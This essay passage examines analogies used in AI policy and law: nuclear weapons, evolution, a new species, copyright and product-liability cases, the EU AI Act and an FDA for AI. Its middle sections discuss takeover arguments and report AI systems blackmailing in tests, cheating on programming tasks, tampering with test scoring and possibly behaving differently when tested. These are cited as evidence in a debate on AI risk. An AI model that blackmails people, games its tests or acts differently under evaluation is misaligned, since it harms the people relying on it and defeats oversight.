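| Scarce material | A bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few plants can make | Training the best models needs advanced chips, which few factories can make |
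| Copying | Every bomb needs its own material | Anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can copy them |
| Civilian use | Most power stations use uranium too weakly enriched for a bomb | The same chips, and often the same model, serve civilians and soldiers |
| Detection | Enrichment and test explosions leave physical traces | Satellites can see a large datacentre but not what it is computing |

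Chips are scarce, like uranium, and officials can count them. This part of the analogy holds up fairly well, but it will weaken each year if the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't fall in the same way.

The most serious difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that a model can be easily copied. Someone who steals a model's weights can give them to everyone without having to train anything, while someone who steals a bomb has only that bomb. Running the model still takes chips, though far fewer than training it. Hendrycks and colleagues know this, and want governments to treat the security of weights as seriously as the tracking of chips. But many companies choose to publish their weights, and no one can recall a file that people have already downloaded.

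Civilian use of AI makes dangerous projects harder to detect. An inspector can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, whereas a datacentre that trains a dangerous model looks much like one that answers customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium on AI partly because nobody could verify it, but MAIM has a similar problem, because rivals would have to tell a threatening project from a harmless one. They suggest that AI programs could inspect a facility's code and report only whether it complies with the rules, though they admit the idea is speculative.

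Stella Biderman, who leads the open-source AI group EleutherAI, thinks the nuclear analogy misleads policymakers. *Hunting for AI metaphors*, a survey of such comparisons by the linguist Brigitte Nerlich, quotes her view that nuclear-style rules won't stop people from building powerful AI but "will protect tech companies from competition". Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since a licensing system would burden groups like Biderman's more than it would burden OpenAI.

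People who agree that AI is like a nuclear weapon can still disagree about policy. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a new Manhattan Project to build advanced AI before China does. Hendrycks and colleagues argue from the same history that such a project would provoke an attack. OpenAI's founders used the comparison to call for inspectors, and Hinton draws on the idea that everybody loses a nuclear war, which gives rivals a reason to cooperate.

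### Evolution

A bomb has no aims, so the nuclear comparison is little help in judging whether an AI system might turn against the people who built it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that it would, and they use evolution to explain why. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) has a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For", whose argument goes roughly like this:

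1. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants.
2. It didn't give people the aim of leaving as many descendants as possible. It gave them desires, such as those for sex and sweet food, that usually had that result at the time.
3. Technology later offered people ways to satisfy the desires without the result, such as contraception and artificial sweeteners.
4. Developers also train an AI by favouring whatever produces good results, without choosing or understanding the motives that form inside it.
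5. So the AI will probably acquire desires that lead to good behaviour in training and to something else once it has more power, and nobody can predict what.
6. A superintelligent AI with such desires would kill everyone in pursuing them, and developers would have no second chance to correct it.

Soares gave an everyday version on the podcast Clearer Thinking. A taste for sugar and fat led people to eat healthily until they invented Oreos. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained".

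Few critics dispute the first three premises, though the gap between human desires and reproduction is smaller than the example of contraception suggests. The world's population has grown from about three billion to more than eight billion since the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960. But birth rates in many rich countries are now too low to maintain their populations, so the gap may be widening.

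Most of the argument has been about the fourth premise. Developers train neural networks by *gradient descent*. They measure the network's error $L$ on some examples, calculate how the error would change if each of the network's weights $\theta$ changed slightly, and then move every weight a small step (of size $\eta$) in the direction that reduces the error:

$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$

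*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) is by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who have a stake in the debate because they founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work. They agree that gradient descent resembles evolution in adjusting something step by step towards an objective. Their main objection to the comparison is that natural selection acts only on the genome. The human genome holds about six billion bits of information and the brain has about 100 trillion connections, or roughly 17,000 connections for every bit. Evolution therefore had to leave most of the brain's wiring to development and learning, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight directly.

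Barnett and colleagues think that human learning is a better base, since it too changes the connections that produce behaviour. If parents raise a child in a culture where everyone condemns lending at interest, the child will almost certainly grow up to condemn it. This example is less reassuring than they intend, because medieval merchants grew up in such a culture and many of them found contracts that amounted to lending at interest under another name. Their upbringing predicted what they would say about usury much better than what they would do when they could profit from it.

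*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* compares training AI to breeding dogs. Breeders, like AI developers and unlike nature, decide what to reward and in which surroundings. They wanted animals that got on with people, and most dogs rarely attack anyone unprompted. The essay argues that human learning lacks this control, because people can't choose what their own brains find rewarding, and brains sometimes reward cruelty. It doesn't claim that the example of dogs settles the matter, since superintelligent dogs might replace humanity with better owners.

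The researcher Quintin Pope adds that natural selection had no chance to correct our taste for ice cream, because our ancestors had no ice cream, whereas developers can correct an AI when it does something they don't want. According to the summary in his *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, modern systems are also exposed to human values during training, which gives them something to learn those values from.

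### What Yudkowsky and Soares can answer

Yudkowsky accepts that gradient descent differs from natural selection, but he thinks the difference makes things worse because he regards gradient descent as blunter. This is hard to reconcile with the point about the genome, unless "blunt" describes the kind of solution the process finds rather than how many weights it can adjust.

*Natural selection vs gradient descent* offers a defence that relies less on the comparison. It argues that a system trained with some reward need not end up wanting that reward or even knowing what it is. Evolution is one example of this general fact about learning, and anyone who dislikes that example can use another. In reply, Charlie Steiner suggests that future systems may do much of their learning after training. Training would then shape a learner, as evolution did, and the analogy would fit better than it does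 now.

The breeding essay agrees that trained systems don't simply pursue their reward. It says they learn behaviour that suits the situations they met in training, much as dogs became suited to living with people. Both sides therefore accept the claim that the evolution analogy supports best, that an AI may end up with goals other than its training objective. They disagree about how far the difference will grow in new situations and whether developers can find and fix it in time. Natural selection can't settle that disagreement, because nobody was checking the results as it went along.

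AI systems themselves are better evidence. In the online appendix to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases that they say fit their theory of "alien drives", including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail and Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on programming tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour is rare, and human rather than alien. They are right that people also cheat and blackmail, but a program that cheats on its tests is still a good example of developers not getting the behaviour they trained for, even if the cheating looks human. An AI that wanted power for ordinary human reasons could also be very dangerous.

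The friendliness of current chatbots is harder to interpret. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it weak evidence because developers trained the chatbots repeatedly until they sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could explain away any good behaviour in this way. A coworker who brings biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody suspects this without a specific reason.

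Both sides also use analogies to argue about the sixth premise. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people who tried to enslave dragons would be burned no matter how slowly the dragons grew up. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody knows anything about dragons. They compare AI to Microsoft instead, which is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but can't take over the world. They expect AI to stay in that middle range long enough for developers to learn from mistakes. Microsoft is a real example, but it is no evidence of how long that period will last for AI.

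### A new species

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, observes in *Human Compatible* (2019) that gorillas now depend on human goodwill because humans became more intelligent than they are. His "gorilla problem" is whether people can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told a TED audience in 2024 that AI is best understood as "something like a new digital species". He asked them not to take this too literally, and went on to describe digital companions and partners. Russell's comparison is meant to suggest a threat, while Suleyman's is meant to suggest companionship. By 2025, Suleyman was arguing that companies should build AI for people, not AI that seems to be a person.

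Russell's version compares humans facing a more intelligent AI to gorillas facing humans, because in both cases the more intelligent party controls the fate of the less intelligent one. The obvious difference is that gorillas never designed humans, tested them or decided what they would learn. Russell's defenders can reply that designing something doesn't guarantee control over it, and that tests help only if a system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

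Intelligence alone did not harm the gorillas, though. People cleared the forests because they wanted farmland, timber and minerals. Hendrycks and colleagues write that we might be as unable to contain a superintelligence as three-year-olds would be to contain an adult. Adults caring for three-year-olds could walk out, but they usually stay and look after them, so the comparison doesn't help us predict whether a superintelligence would want to escape.

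Only some of the frightening conclusions therefore depend on the AI having aims of its own. An AI that seizes power against everyone's wishes, or resists being switched off, must be pursuing something. But a government that uses perfectly obedient AI to dominate its rivals supplies the aim itself, as does a terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a gradual loss of control, in which people hand over decisions until they can't manage without the machines. This could happen even if no AI had aims of its own.

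"Aims" in this sense don't require feelings. A chess program pursues checkmate without caring about it, and an AI agent can pursue a goal that a company gives it in the same way. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had been given a test, and some of them tried to interfere with its scoring. OpenAI set their goal but did not choose their methods. Such agents are more worrying than an obedient tool but still some way from a rival species. Getting from these cases to the gorilla problem requires an argument that AI systems will develop lasting aims that conflict with ours, and the evolution analogy was supposed to provide it.

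In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak raises three objections to comparing AI to a new species. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees' brains, so people who accept the comparison might expect an AI with a "brain" three times the size of ours to be to us what we are to chimpanzees. Barak's first objection is that intelligence and agency evolved together in humans, but engineers may be able to build one without the other. Second, he is sure that somebody will eventually build an AI that resembles an individual creature, but he doubts that most powerful AIs will resemble one. Third, intelligence is a collection of skills, so AI may be far ahead of people in some and behind in others for a long time.

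Barak estimated how long. If the hardest skill takes $X$ orders of magnitude more computing power than the easiest, and computing power doubles every two years, the period lasts about

$X \times \log_2 10 \times 2 \approx 6.6X \text{ years}$

He rounded this to $7X$. But companies have also been spending more, and Hendrycks and colleagues report that investment in AI training doubled every year for nearly a decade. If spending doubles every year and computing power per dollar doubles every two years, total computing power doubles 1.5 times a year, and the period shrinks to about $2.2X$ years. For skills that differ by a factor of 1,000, that is under seven years instead of twenty. Spending can't double forever, so the actual period is probably between these two estimates. Barak's objection concerns how soon AI might surpass people at everything and doesn't rule out that it will.

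### Possibility and probability

Matthew Barnett criticised this way of arguing in *Against most AI risk analogies* (2024). He collected examples from people who worry about AI, who had compared it to an alien, an octopus, an actress playing a part and the sorcerer's apprentice. He thinks such comparisons suggest a detailed model of how AI will behave when there is none behind them, and that people choose them for their effect. He asked why the researcher Ajeya Cotra had compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming at first but tear your face off as an adult, rather than a golden retriever.

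Cotra could answer that people have spent thousands of years breeding dogs to be safe companions and nobody has done this with AI. But developers do select AI systems for friendliness, so the strength of this answer depends on whether training resembles breeding, and comparing AI to either animal can't settle that. Barnett wants people to argue directly about how AI systems work. This is good advice for existing systems, but it is harder to follow for systems that nobody has built yet. Barnett himself resorts to what he calls a deliberately evocative picture of AI systems that grow up inside human society and do human-shaped jobs.

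Barak is less opposed to metaphors, which he uses in his own teaching. He objects to articles arguing that AI is just like something else and therefore is nothing new or will certainly have a particular effect. He prefers narrower claims such as "This aspect of AI is like X".

One can defend the alarming analogies by asking less of them. A single real case is enough to show that something can happen. Humans show that a process which selects for one thing can produce a creature that wants another. In symbols, if $A$ is such a process and $B$ is a mismatch that ends badly for whoever set the goal, one clear case shows that

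$P(B \mid A) > 0$

A single case that ended badly doesn't show that the probability of a bad outcome is high, especially if the case was chosen because it ended badly. The example of the dog, chosen because it ended well, shows only that the probability is less than 1. Estimating the probability would require many cases chosen regardless of how they ended, and some reason to think that AI belongs in the same group.

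This distinction matters because many of Yudkowsky and Soares' critics accept that a disaster is possible. In a comment under *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the philosopher William MacAskill calls the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, and gives a range of 1% to 40% as an example. He disputes the book's claim that a takeover is overwhelmingly likely. An analogy showing that AI could turn against people doesn't answer MacAskill, because he already accepts that possibility. To answer him, Yudkowsky and Soares need their further premises about failures that nobody can detect or repair in time.

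A possible harm can justify action if it is large enough. Hendrycks and colleagues write that Manhattan Project physicists worried the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton decided that a chance of more than three in a million would be too high, and the test went ahead because calculations put the risk below that. The physicists knew enough about nuclear reactions to calculate the risk, but nobody can yet do the same for superintelligence. MacAskill thinks a risk in his range calls for many measures at once, including ways to slow AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt, which is much easier to justify if the risk is 95% than if it is 5%.

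Comparing AI to the bomb, natural selection or the gorilla means judging it by something familiar. Yet people who make these comparisons often say that AI is unlike anything before it, and criticise those who call it a normal technology for forcing it into a familiar mould. The rebellious machine is also a familiar idea, and older than the computer. Robots wipe out humanity in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* Someone who wants to regulate chips like uranium has to show that chips share the property that made regulating uranium work, just as someone who wants to treat AI like electricity has to show that AI will spread as slowly. Yudkowsky and Soares are in a particularly awkward position. They reject the record of cars and aeroplanes, which engineers made safer through trial and error, because they think superintelligence would allow no second try, but they use human evolution to predict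 what it will want.

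## How courts and regulators fit AI into existing categories

When judges or regulators compare AI to something older, they are usually deciding which rules apply to it. Matthijs Maas's survey for the Institute for Law & AI sorts 55 such comparisons into five groups: what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (an agent, a pattern-matcher), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal), what people use it for (a companion, a weapon) and what it causes unintentionally (pollution, a shift in values). The choice of comparison affects which questions come up. Someone who thinks of AI as a companion will worry about privacy and misplaced trust, while someone who thinks of it as a judge will ask about bias and the right to a fair hearing.

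Maas also distinguishes five stages at which a comparison or description can affect policy:

| Stage | Example | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Electric cars as "computers on wheels" | Kept engineers and investors interested after General Motors cancelled its EV1 |
| Research on impacts | Software code as legal text | Drew legal scholars into studying what code does to people |
| Setting the agenda | Weapons described by the injuries they inflict | Helped campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines, but did less for the campaign against "killer robots" |
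| Making policy | Nanotechnology as asbestos or genetically modified organisms | Influenced the early public debate |
| Applying the law | Search engines as newspaper editors | Guided American courts in censorship cases in the mid-2000s |

Maas collected these examples from other scholars, and most of them show that people made a comparison but not that it affected the outcome. Engineers might have kept working on electric cars regardless of what people called them. Evidence from the last stage is easier to check because judges have to publish their reasons.

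Maas holds that a metaphor can be more or less suitable for some purpose, but not wrong. A court has less freedom to choose a comparison than this suggests, because the rule it applies already has a purpose. A comparison fails in court if the new thing lacks the property that the rule depends on.

### Teaching a model and teaching a child

American copyright law allows some copying without the owner's permission as *fair use*. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the work. They are more likely to excuse copying that serves a new purpose, which lawyers call a transformative use.

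Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them, then trained its Claude models on selections from both collections. Three authors sued, and Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided the main questions in *Bartz v. Anthropic* in his *Order on Fair Use* (June 2025).

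The authors were the first to compare the model to a person. They argued that training Claude was like training someone to read and write, so they should be able to forbid it. Alsup used the same comparison against them. He wrote that people may have to pay to get a book, but it would be unthinkable to charge them each time they remembered it or drew on it in their own writing.

Alsup returned to the comparison under the fourth factor. The authors predicted an explosion of competing books. Alsup assumed they were right, but answered that they might as well complain about "training schoolchildren to write well", which would also produce competing works. In his view, copyright protects authors against copying, not competition, so the relevant question was whether the public received the authors' own expression. The authors did not claim that Claude had given any user an infringing copy, so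 on this point Claude and a well-taught child were alike. Alsup added that the case would have been different if Claude's output had infringed.

Two days later, Judge Vincent Chhabria of the same court called this an "inapt analogy" in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors over the training of Meta's Llama models. In his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), he reasoned that copyright exists to preserve people's incentive to create, so the relevant property was how many competing works one person could produce, and with how little effort.

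Chhabria called the resulting harm *market dilution*. If each new romance novel takes a thousandth of a sale from an existing one, one more novel does no noticeable damage, but a million more would take a thousand sales. He thought Agatha Christie's books would probably keep selling, but the next Agatha Christie might never get noticed. Easterbrook had argued that cheaper copying does not call for different law, but Chhabria thought a large enough fall in the cost of writing could change the outcome of an existing legal test.

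Chhabria also rejected the comparison with human reading when doing so helped Meta. Law professors who supported the authors had argued that a model trained on a book is like a person reading one, so Meta's purpose was not new. Chhabria replied that a model learns by predicting a missing word, adjusting itself and repeating this billions or trillions of times, which is not how people read. He also treated scale as a point in Meta's favor under the first factor, though it counted against Meta under the fourth. A professor who copies a book for a student helps one person, he said, whereas anyone can use Llama to create something.

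The comparison with a human reader can therefore support different legal conclusions. The professors used it to argue that Meta was doing nothing new with the books, while Alsup used it to argue that nobody could charge for what Anthropic was doing with them.

### How much the comparison mattered

Alsup would probably have reached the same result without the comparison to schoolchildren. He found the training "exceedingly transformative", and he had a precedent for the view that copyright does not shield authors from competition. But the comparison made it easier to dismiss the authors' prediction of a flood of new books without asking how large it would be.

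Chhabria rejected the comparison, but Meta still won. He wrote that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, but the thirteen authors had barely mentioned market dilution and offered no evidence that it affected their own books. Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on their sales after Llama 3 came out. Chhabria's criticism of Alsup therefore gave future plaintiffs an argument to use but did not help these authors.

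Rightsholders welcomed the criticism. The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* calls the comparison with schoolchildren absurd, because of AI's speed and scale and its ability to memorise and regurgitate books. The point about speed and scale is strong, but the one about regurgitation doesn't fit the case, since the authors had not alleged that any copies reached Claude's users. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now* (2025) is more sceptical of Chhabria, and argues that the evidence so far shows AI mostly enhancing human work rather than replacing it. Whether AI books displace human ones is a factual question that future plaintiffs could try to answer with sales figures.

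The most expensive part of *Bartz* fell into a familiar category, taking books without paying for them, and did not concern how models learn. Alsup ruled that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library out of pirated books, regardless of what it later did with some of them. The company settled in August 2025 for about $1.5 billion, and Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC* notes that the settlement covers only past liability for pirated works.

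On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training. It ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. According to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training*, ROSS trained the system on roughly 25,000 memos based on headnotes, the short summaries that Westlaw's editors write for judicial opinions. The Legal 500's *Third Circuit Ruling In AI Copyright Lawsuit Rejects Fair Use Defense* (2026) reports that the judges treated the dispute as an ordinary copyright case, although ROSS had presented it as one about the future of AI.

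The purpose of the copying was again what mattered. ROSS used the headnotes to help lawyers find relevant law, as Westlaw does, and the opinions themselves were freely available. The court wrote, "Ease is not a justification for copying", according to National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*. ROSS's program returned passages from existing opinions and wrote nothing new, and the court expressly distinguished it from generative AI.

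The judges in *ROSS* counted the loss of licensing fees for training data as a harm, which Alsup and Chhabria had both refused to do. Chhabria had reasoned that any copyright owner could claim to have lost a fee for the disputed use, so counting such fees when the use is transformative would decide every case in the owner's favour. The rulings can be reconciled, because the Third Circuit considered ROSS's use barely transformative. But authors will still cite the decision against the makers of chatbots. The Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) lists the consolidated cases against OpenAI and Microsoft as still pending.

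### Is a chatbot's reply speech, and is the app a product?

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots that play fictional characters on the company's app, Character.AI. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write. American courts had earlier refused to hold a record company liable for a suicide that the victim's family blamed on an Ozzy Osbourne song.

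In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. Her order gives an unusually clear account of how a legal comparison should work. She asked how Character.AI resembles media that the First Amendment protects, not just whether it does. The Supreme Court had protected video games in 2011 because they communicate ideas, as books and films do. Conway thought the company had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model do the same, and she was not prepared to treat them as speech at that stage.

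Lawyers disagree about whether free speech protection depends on a speaker who means something or on the audience's interest in hearing ideas. Under the first view, a chatbot's reply may not qualify unless its designers count as the speakers, while under the second the source matters much less. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson relied partly on listeners' interests when they argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment should usually protect what AI systems write. Conway gave this view some weight by allowing the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech.

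Garcia also claimed that the app was a defective product. Product liability lets an injured person recover from a manufacturer without proving carelessness, partly because the manufacturer is best placed to make the product safe. Courts generally don't extend it to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the court likened a chart to a compass and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use one.

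Conway divided the app in a similar way. She treated it as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as the failure to check users' ages, but not for those about ideas expressed in the conversations. A missing age check fits this division well, since the company could add one without changing what the characters say. The division works badly for other features, such as a chatbot's being trained to be affectionate so that people keep talking to it, because that is a design decision that takes effect entirely through words.

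The order was preliminary. Conway took Garcia's allegations as true, as judges must at that stage, and did not decide whether the app had caused the death. In November 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Garcia had also sued Google, and in January 2026 both companies agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

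Lawmakers can settle whether AI is a product by defining it as one. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products sold from December 2026. In the United States, senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill in 2025 that would classify AI systems as products. Courts applying such a definition don't have to decide whether software is a product, but they still have to decide what makes a chatbot defective.

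Maas expected the comparison between chatbots and search engines to matter more. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects internet companies from liability for what other people post. *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, in The Regulatory Review, explains that a court might extend this protection to a chatbot's maker if it likened the chatbot to a search engine, but not if it considered the chatbot a provider of content. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that a program that writes poetry goes beyond selecting what others have written. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss the case, so this comparison played no part in her decision.

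### The EU AI Act as product safety law

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Most of its rules for high-risk systems follow the method that the EU uses for toys, lifts and machinery:

1. Legislators set general safety requirements.
2. Standards bodies turn these into detailed technical standards.
3. The manufacturer checks the product against the requirements, usually by following the standards, and documents the result. For some products an outside body has to do the checking.
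4. The manufacturer attaches the CE mark and may sell the product throughout the EU.
5. National authorities monitor the market and can order a dangerous product off it.

This method depends on the manufacturer knowing what the product is for. The Act defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use its provider specifies, for example in instructions or advertising. A company that sells software for sorting job applications knows employers will use it to choose whom to interview, so the company can test whether the software rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, and employers can learn what it was not designed to do. The Act classes such software as high-risk because of this use.

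The method also depends on the product staying much the same after the check, as a lift does. AI systems can change, so legislators extended the product model by requiring a new assessment after a substantial modification and making providers keep monitoring their systems after sale.

In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the draft for borrowing the EU's product-safety model. They pointed out that most providers of high-risk systems would assess their own compliance, and that private standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights would make many of the important choices. Engineers can agree on how much weight a lift cable should bear, but the acceptable difference in error rates between ethnic groups is partly a moral question, which a technical committee has no special authority to answer.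 Legislators later required some users of high-risk systems, mainly public bodies, to assess a system's effects on people's rights before using it.

General-purpose models were harder to classify. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no separate rules for them. The same language model can write a birthday poem, sort job applications or advise a patient, and its developer can't list every use, let alone test each one. If legislators had treated every general-purpose model as high-risk, developers would have had to assess more uses than they could list. Leaving the models out would have made a small firm that built a recruitment tool on one responsible for faults it had no way to inspect.

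After ChatGPT appeared, legislators wrote separate duties that depend on the model rather than its purpose. Developers must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

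The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Engineers estimate this number as

$C \approx 6ND$

where $N$ is the number of weights in the model and $D$ is the number of tokens in its training data. A model with 400 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs about

$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25}$

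operations, well above the threshold. The number is easy to check, but it measures effort and not danger. If a better method halves the computing needed for the same ability, some equally capable models will fall below the line.

Maas calls this kind of failure "governance misspecification", in which the measure named in a law no longer serves the law's goal. His examples include American export controls of the 1990s, whose thresholds for "high-performance computers" were based on far too static a view of the technology. The AI Act's drafters partly anticipated the problem by allowing the Commission to change the Act's threshold and to designate a model on other grounds.

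Even after these changes, the Act follows product law in generally exempting research, testing and development that take place before a system or model goes on the market. This exemption suits toys, which can't hurt a child before they leave the factory, better than AI agents, which can do harm during testing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were undergoing a test at the time.

### A Food and Drug Administration for AI

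The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a new drug off the market until the manufacturer shows it is safe and effective. Andrew Tutt proposed a similar agency in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recommended an FDA-like safety review of AI to American senators in May 2023. An essay published by the Rockefeller Foundation contrasts "an FDA for AI" with "an MPAA for AI", named after the film industry's trade association. The first suggests that government inspects and approves AI applications, and the second that the industry regulates itself. The essay objects that both comparisons hide the fact that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a distinct industry or set of products.

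Approval works for drugs because of several properties. Every tablet contains the same substance. The manufacturer applies to treat a stated condition, and people who take the drug later respond much as the people in the trials did. Suppose a trial gives a drug to $n$ people and none has a certain serious reaction. The highest rate $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

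$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \dfrac{3}{n}$

If none of 3,000 people is harmed, the true rate of harm is probably below one in a thousand. A developer could make the same calculation after 3,000 test conversations with a chatbot, but only if later conversations resembled the tests. Some users will deliberately look for requests that the testers missed, and some AI systems may behave differently when being tested. Even a failure rate of one in a thousand would mean a million failures a day for a service that answers a billion requests daily.

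Drug approval doesn't fully control how people use a drug, since American doctors may prescribe it for conditions the FDA never considered. But a doctor has to make that decision, and the number of conditions to treat is limited. Nearly every use of a general-purpose chatbot is unapproved in this sense, and no trained professional has to sign off on it.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell found that FDA-style approval fits AI poorly, partly because the product is hard to define, its possible harms are deeply uncertain, and many companies can be involved in making and using one model. They did not reject approval altogether, and suggested that better testing methods and experience with other AI rules could remove some of these obstacles. The Rockefeller Foundation essay's objection is also weaker against an agency that approved only the most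 powerful models, because few companies make them.

The burden of proof is the part of drug regulation that carries over best to AI. A drug company has to produce evidence that its product is safe, and the agency can refuse permission without showing that the product is dangerous. This rule could be useful for AI even if the tests were less conclusive than a drug trial, although the agency would then have to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

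The FDA already regulates AI in medicine, mostly through a different procedure from the one it uses for drugs. It has authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled medical devices, most of them because the manufacturer showed that the device was "substantially equivalent" to an older one. This is regulation by analogy, in which the new device must have the same intended use as the older one and any technical differences must not raise different questions about safety. Small differences can accumulate over successive approvals until the latest device has little in common with the first. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the ancestry of a recalled metal hip implant through 95 earlier devices. People who ask for an FDA for AI usually have drug trials in mind, but such an agency might easily come to approve each model because it resembled the last.

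### Crootof on autonomous weapons, and a reply

An autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further instructions from a person. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (2018), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof considers four things that lawyers might compare it to, and finds that each misrepresents something that matters to the law:

- **A weapon.** Governments must already check whether new weapons are lawful, and commanders answer for how they use them. But a rifle doesn't choose whom to shoot, so this comparison understates what the system does on its own.
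- **A combatant.** Soldiers make decisions and can stand trial for war crimes. A machine can't understand a legal order or suffer a punishment.
- **A child soldier.** Children can act independently without bearing full responsibility, and the law blames the people who recruited them. The comparison still credits the machine with too much independence.
- **An animal combatant.** A trained dog can do something its handler didn't intend. But this comparison also overstates the machine's independence, and the law of war has little to say about animals.

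All four are also single creatures or objects with a body. An autonomous weapon system could consist of software that links sensors in one place to missiles in another, and lawyers who picture a robot soldier may not think of regulating such a system. Crootof accepts that analogies are useful because they extend existing law to new technology and leave fewer gaps. But she argues that they can't be stretched far enough to cover autonomous weapons, so governments need to add new law. She and BJ Ard, cited by the Institute for Law & AI, have also warned that an analogy that serves an immediate aim "may gloss over critical distinctions", with lasting consequences.

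Judges rely on existing categories because they have to decide the cases before them and have nothing else to start from. Judge Conway could not make Megan Garcia wait for Congress to pass a law about chatbots. Cass Sunstein's *On Analogical Reasoning* (1993) adds that analogy lets judges who disagree about fundamental principles agree that one case resembles another. A later court can narrow or drop a poor comparison. Judge Chhabria objected within two days to the comparison between training AI and teaching schoolchildren to write, although the Supreme Court took 39 years to abandon *Olmstead*'s account of wiretapping.

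Case-by-case correction works only if some cases reach higher courts. Anthropic and Character Technologies both settled, which may well have been best for the people who sued them, but it meant that no higher court examined either judge's reasoning. Companies that expect many similar lawsuits have a reason to settle the ones they are likely to lose and appeal the ones they might win, so the resulting precedents may be a biased sample.

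Crootof's argument is much stronger for autonomous weapons than for copyright. Few courts review decisions to attack, most of the evidence is secret, and a better analogy in a later case can't help someone the weapon has already killed. In a copyright case, a court that corrects its mistake can usually order the loser to pay.

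## How a change of framing opens or closes debate

Donald Schön, who taught urban planning at MIT, thought the right comparison could help people see a solution they had missed. In *Generative metaphor* (Schön, 1993), a chapter first published in 1979, he describes researchers developing a paintbrush with synthetic bristles. Their brush put paint on in lumps, while natural bristles left a smooth coat. They split the ends of the bristles, because natural bristles have split ends, and tried different thicknesses, but neither helped. Then one of the researchers remarked that a paintbrush is a kind of pump.

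A pump moves liquid through channels, so the researchers began to look at the spaces between the bristles. When pressed against a surface, natural bristles bent in a gentle curve, but synthetic ones bent at a sharp angle, which might pinch the channels. The researchers found ways to make the synthetic bristles curve, and the paint flowed more smoothly. Schön called this comparison a *generative metaphor* because it produced new observations and an invention. He noted that the researchers saw the brush as a pump before they could say what the two had in common. Gentner's rules don't fully explain this, since they start from relations a person already knows.

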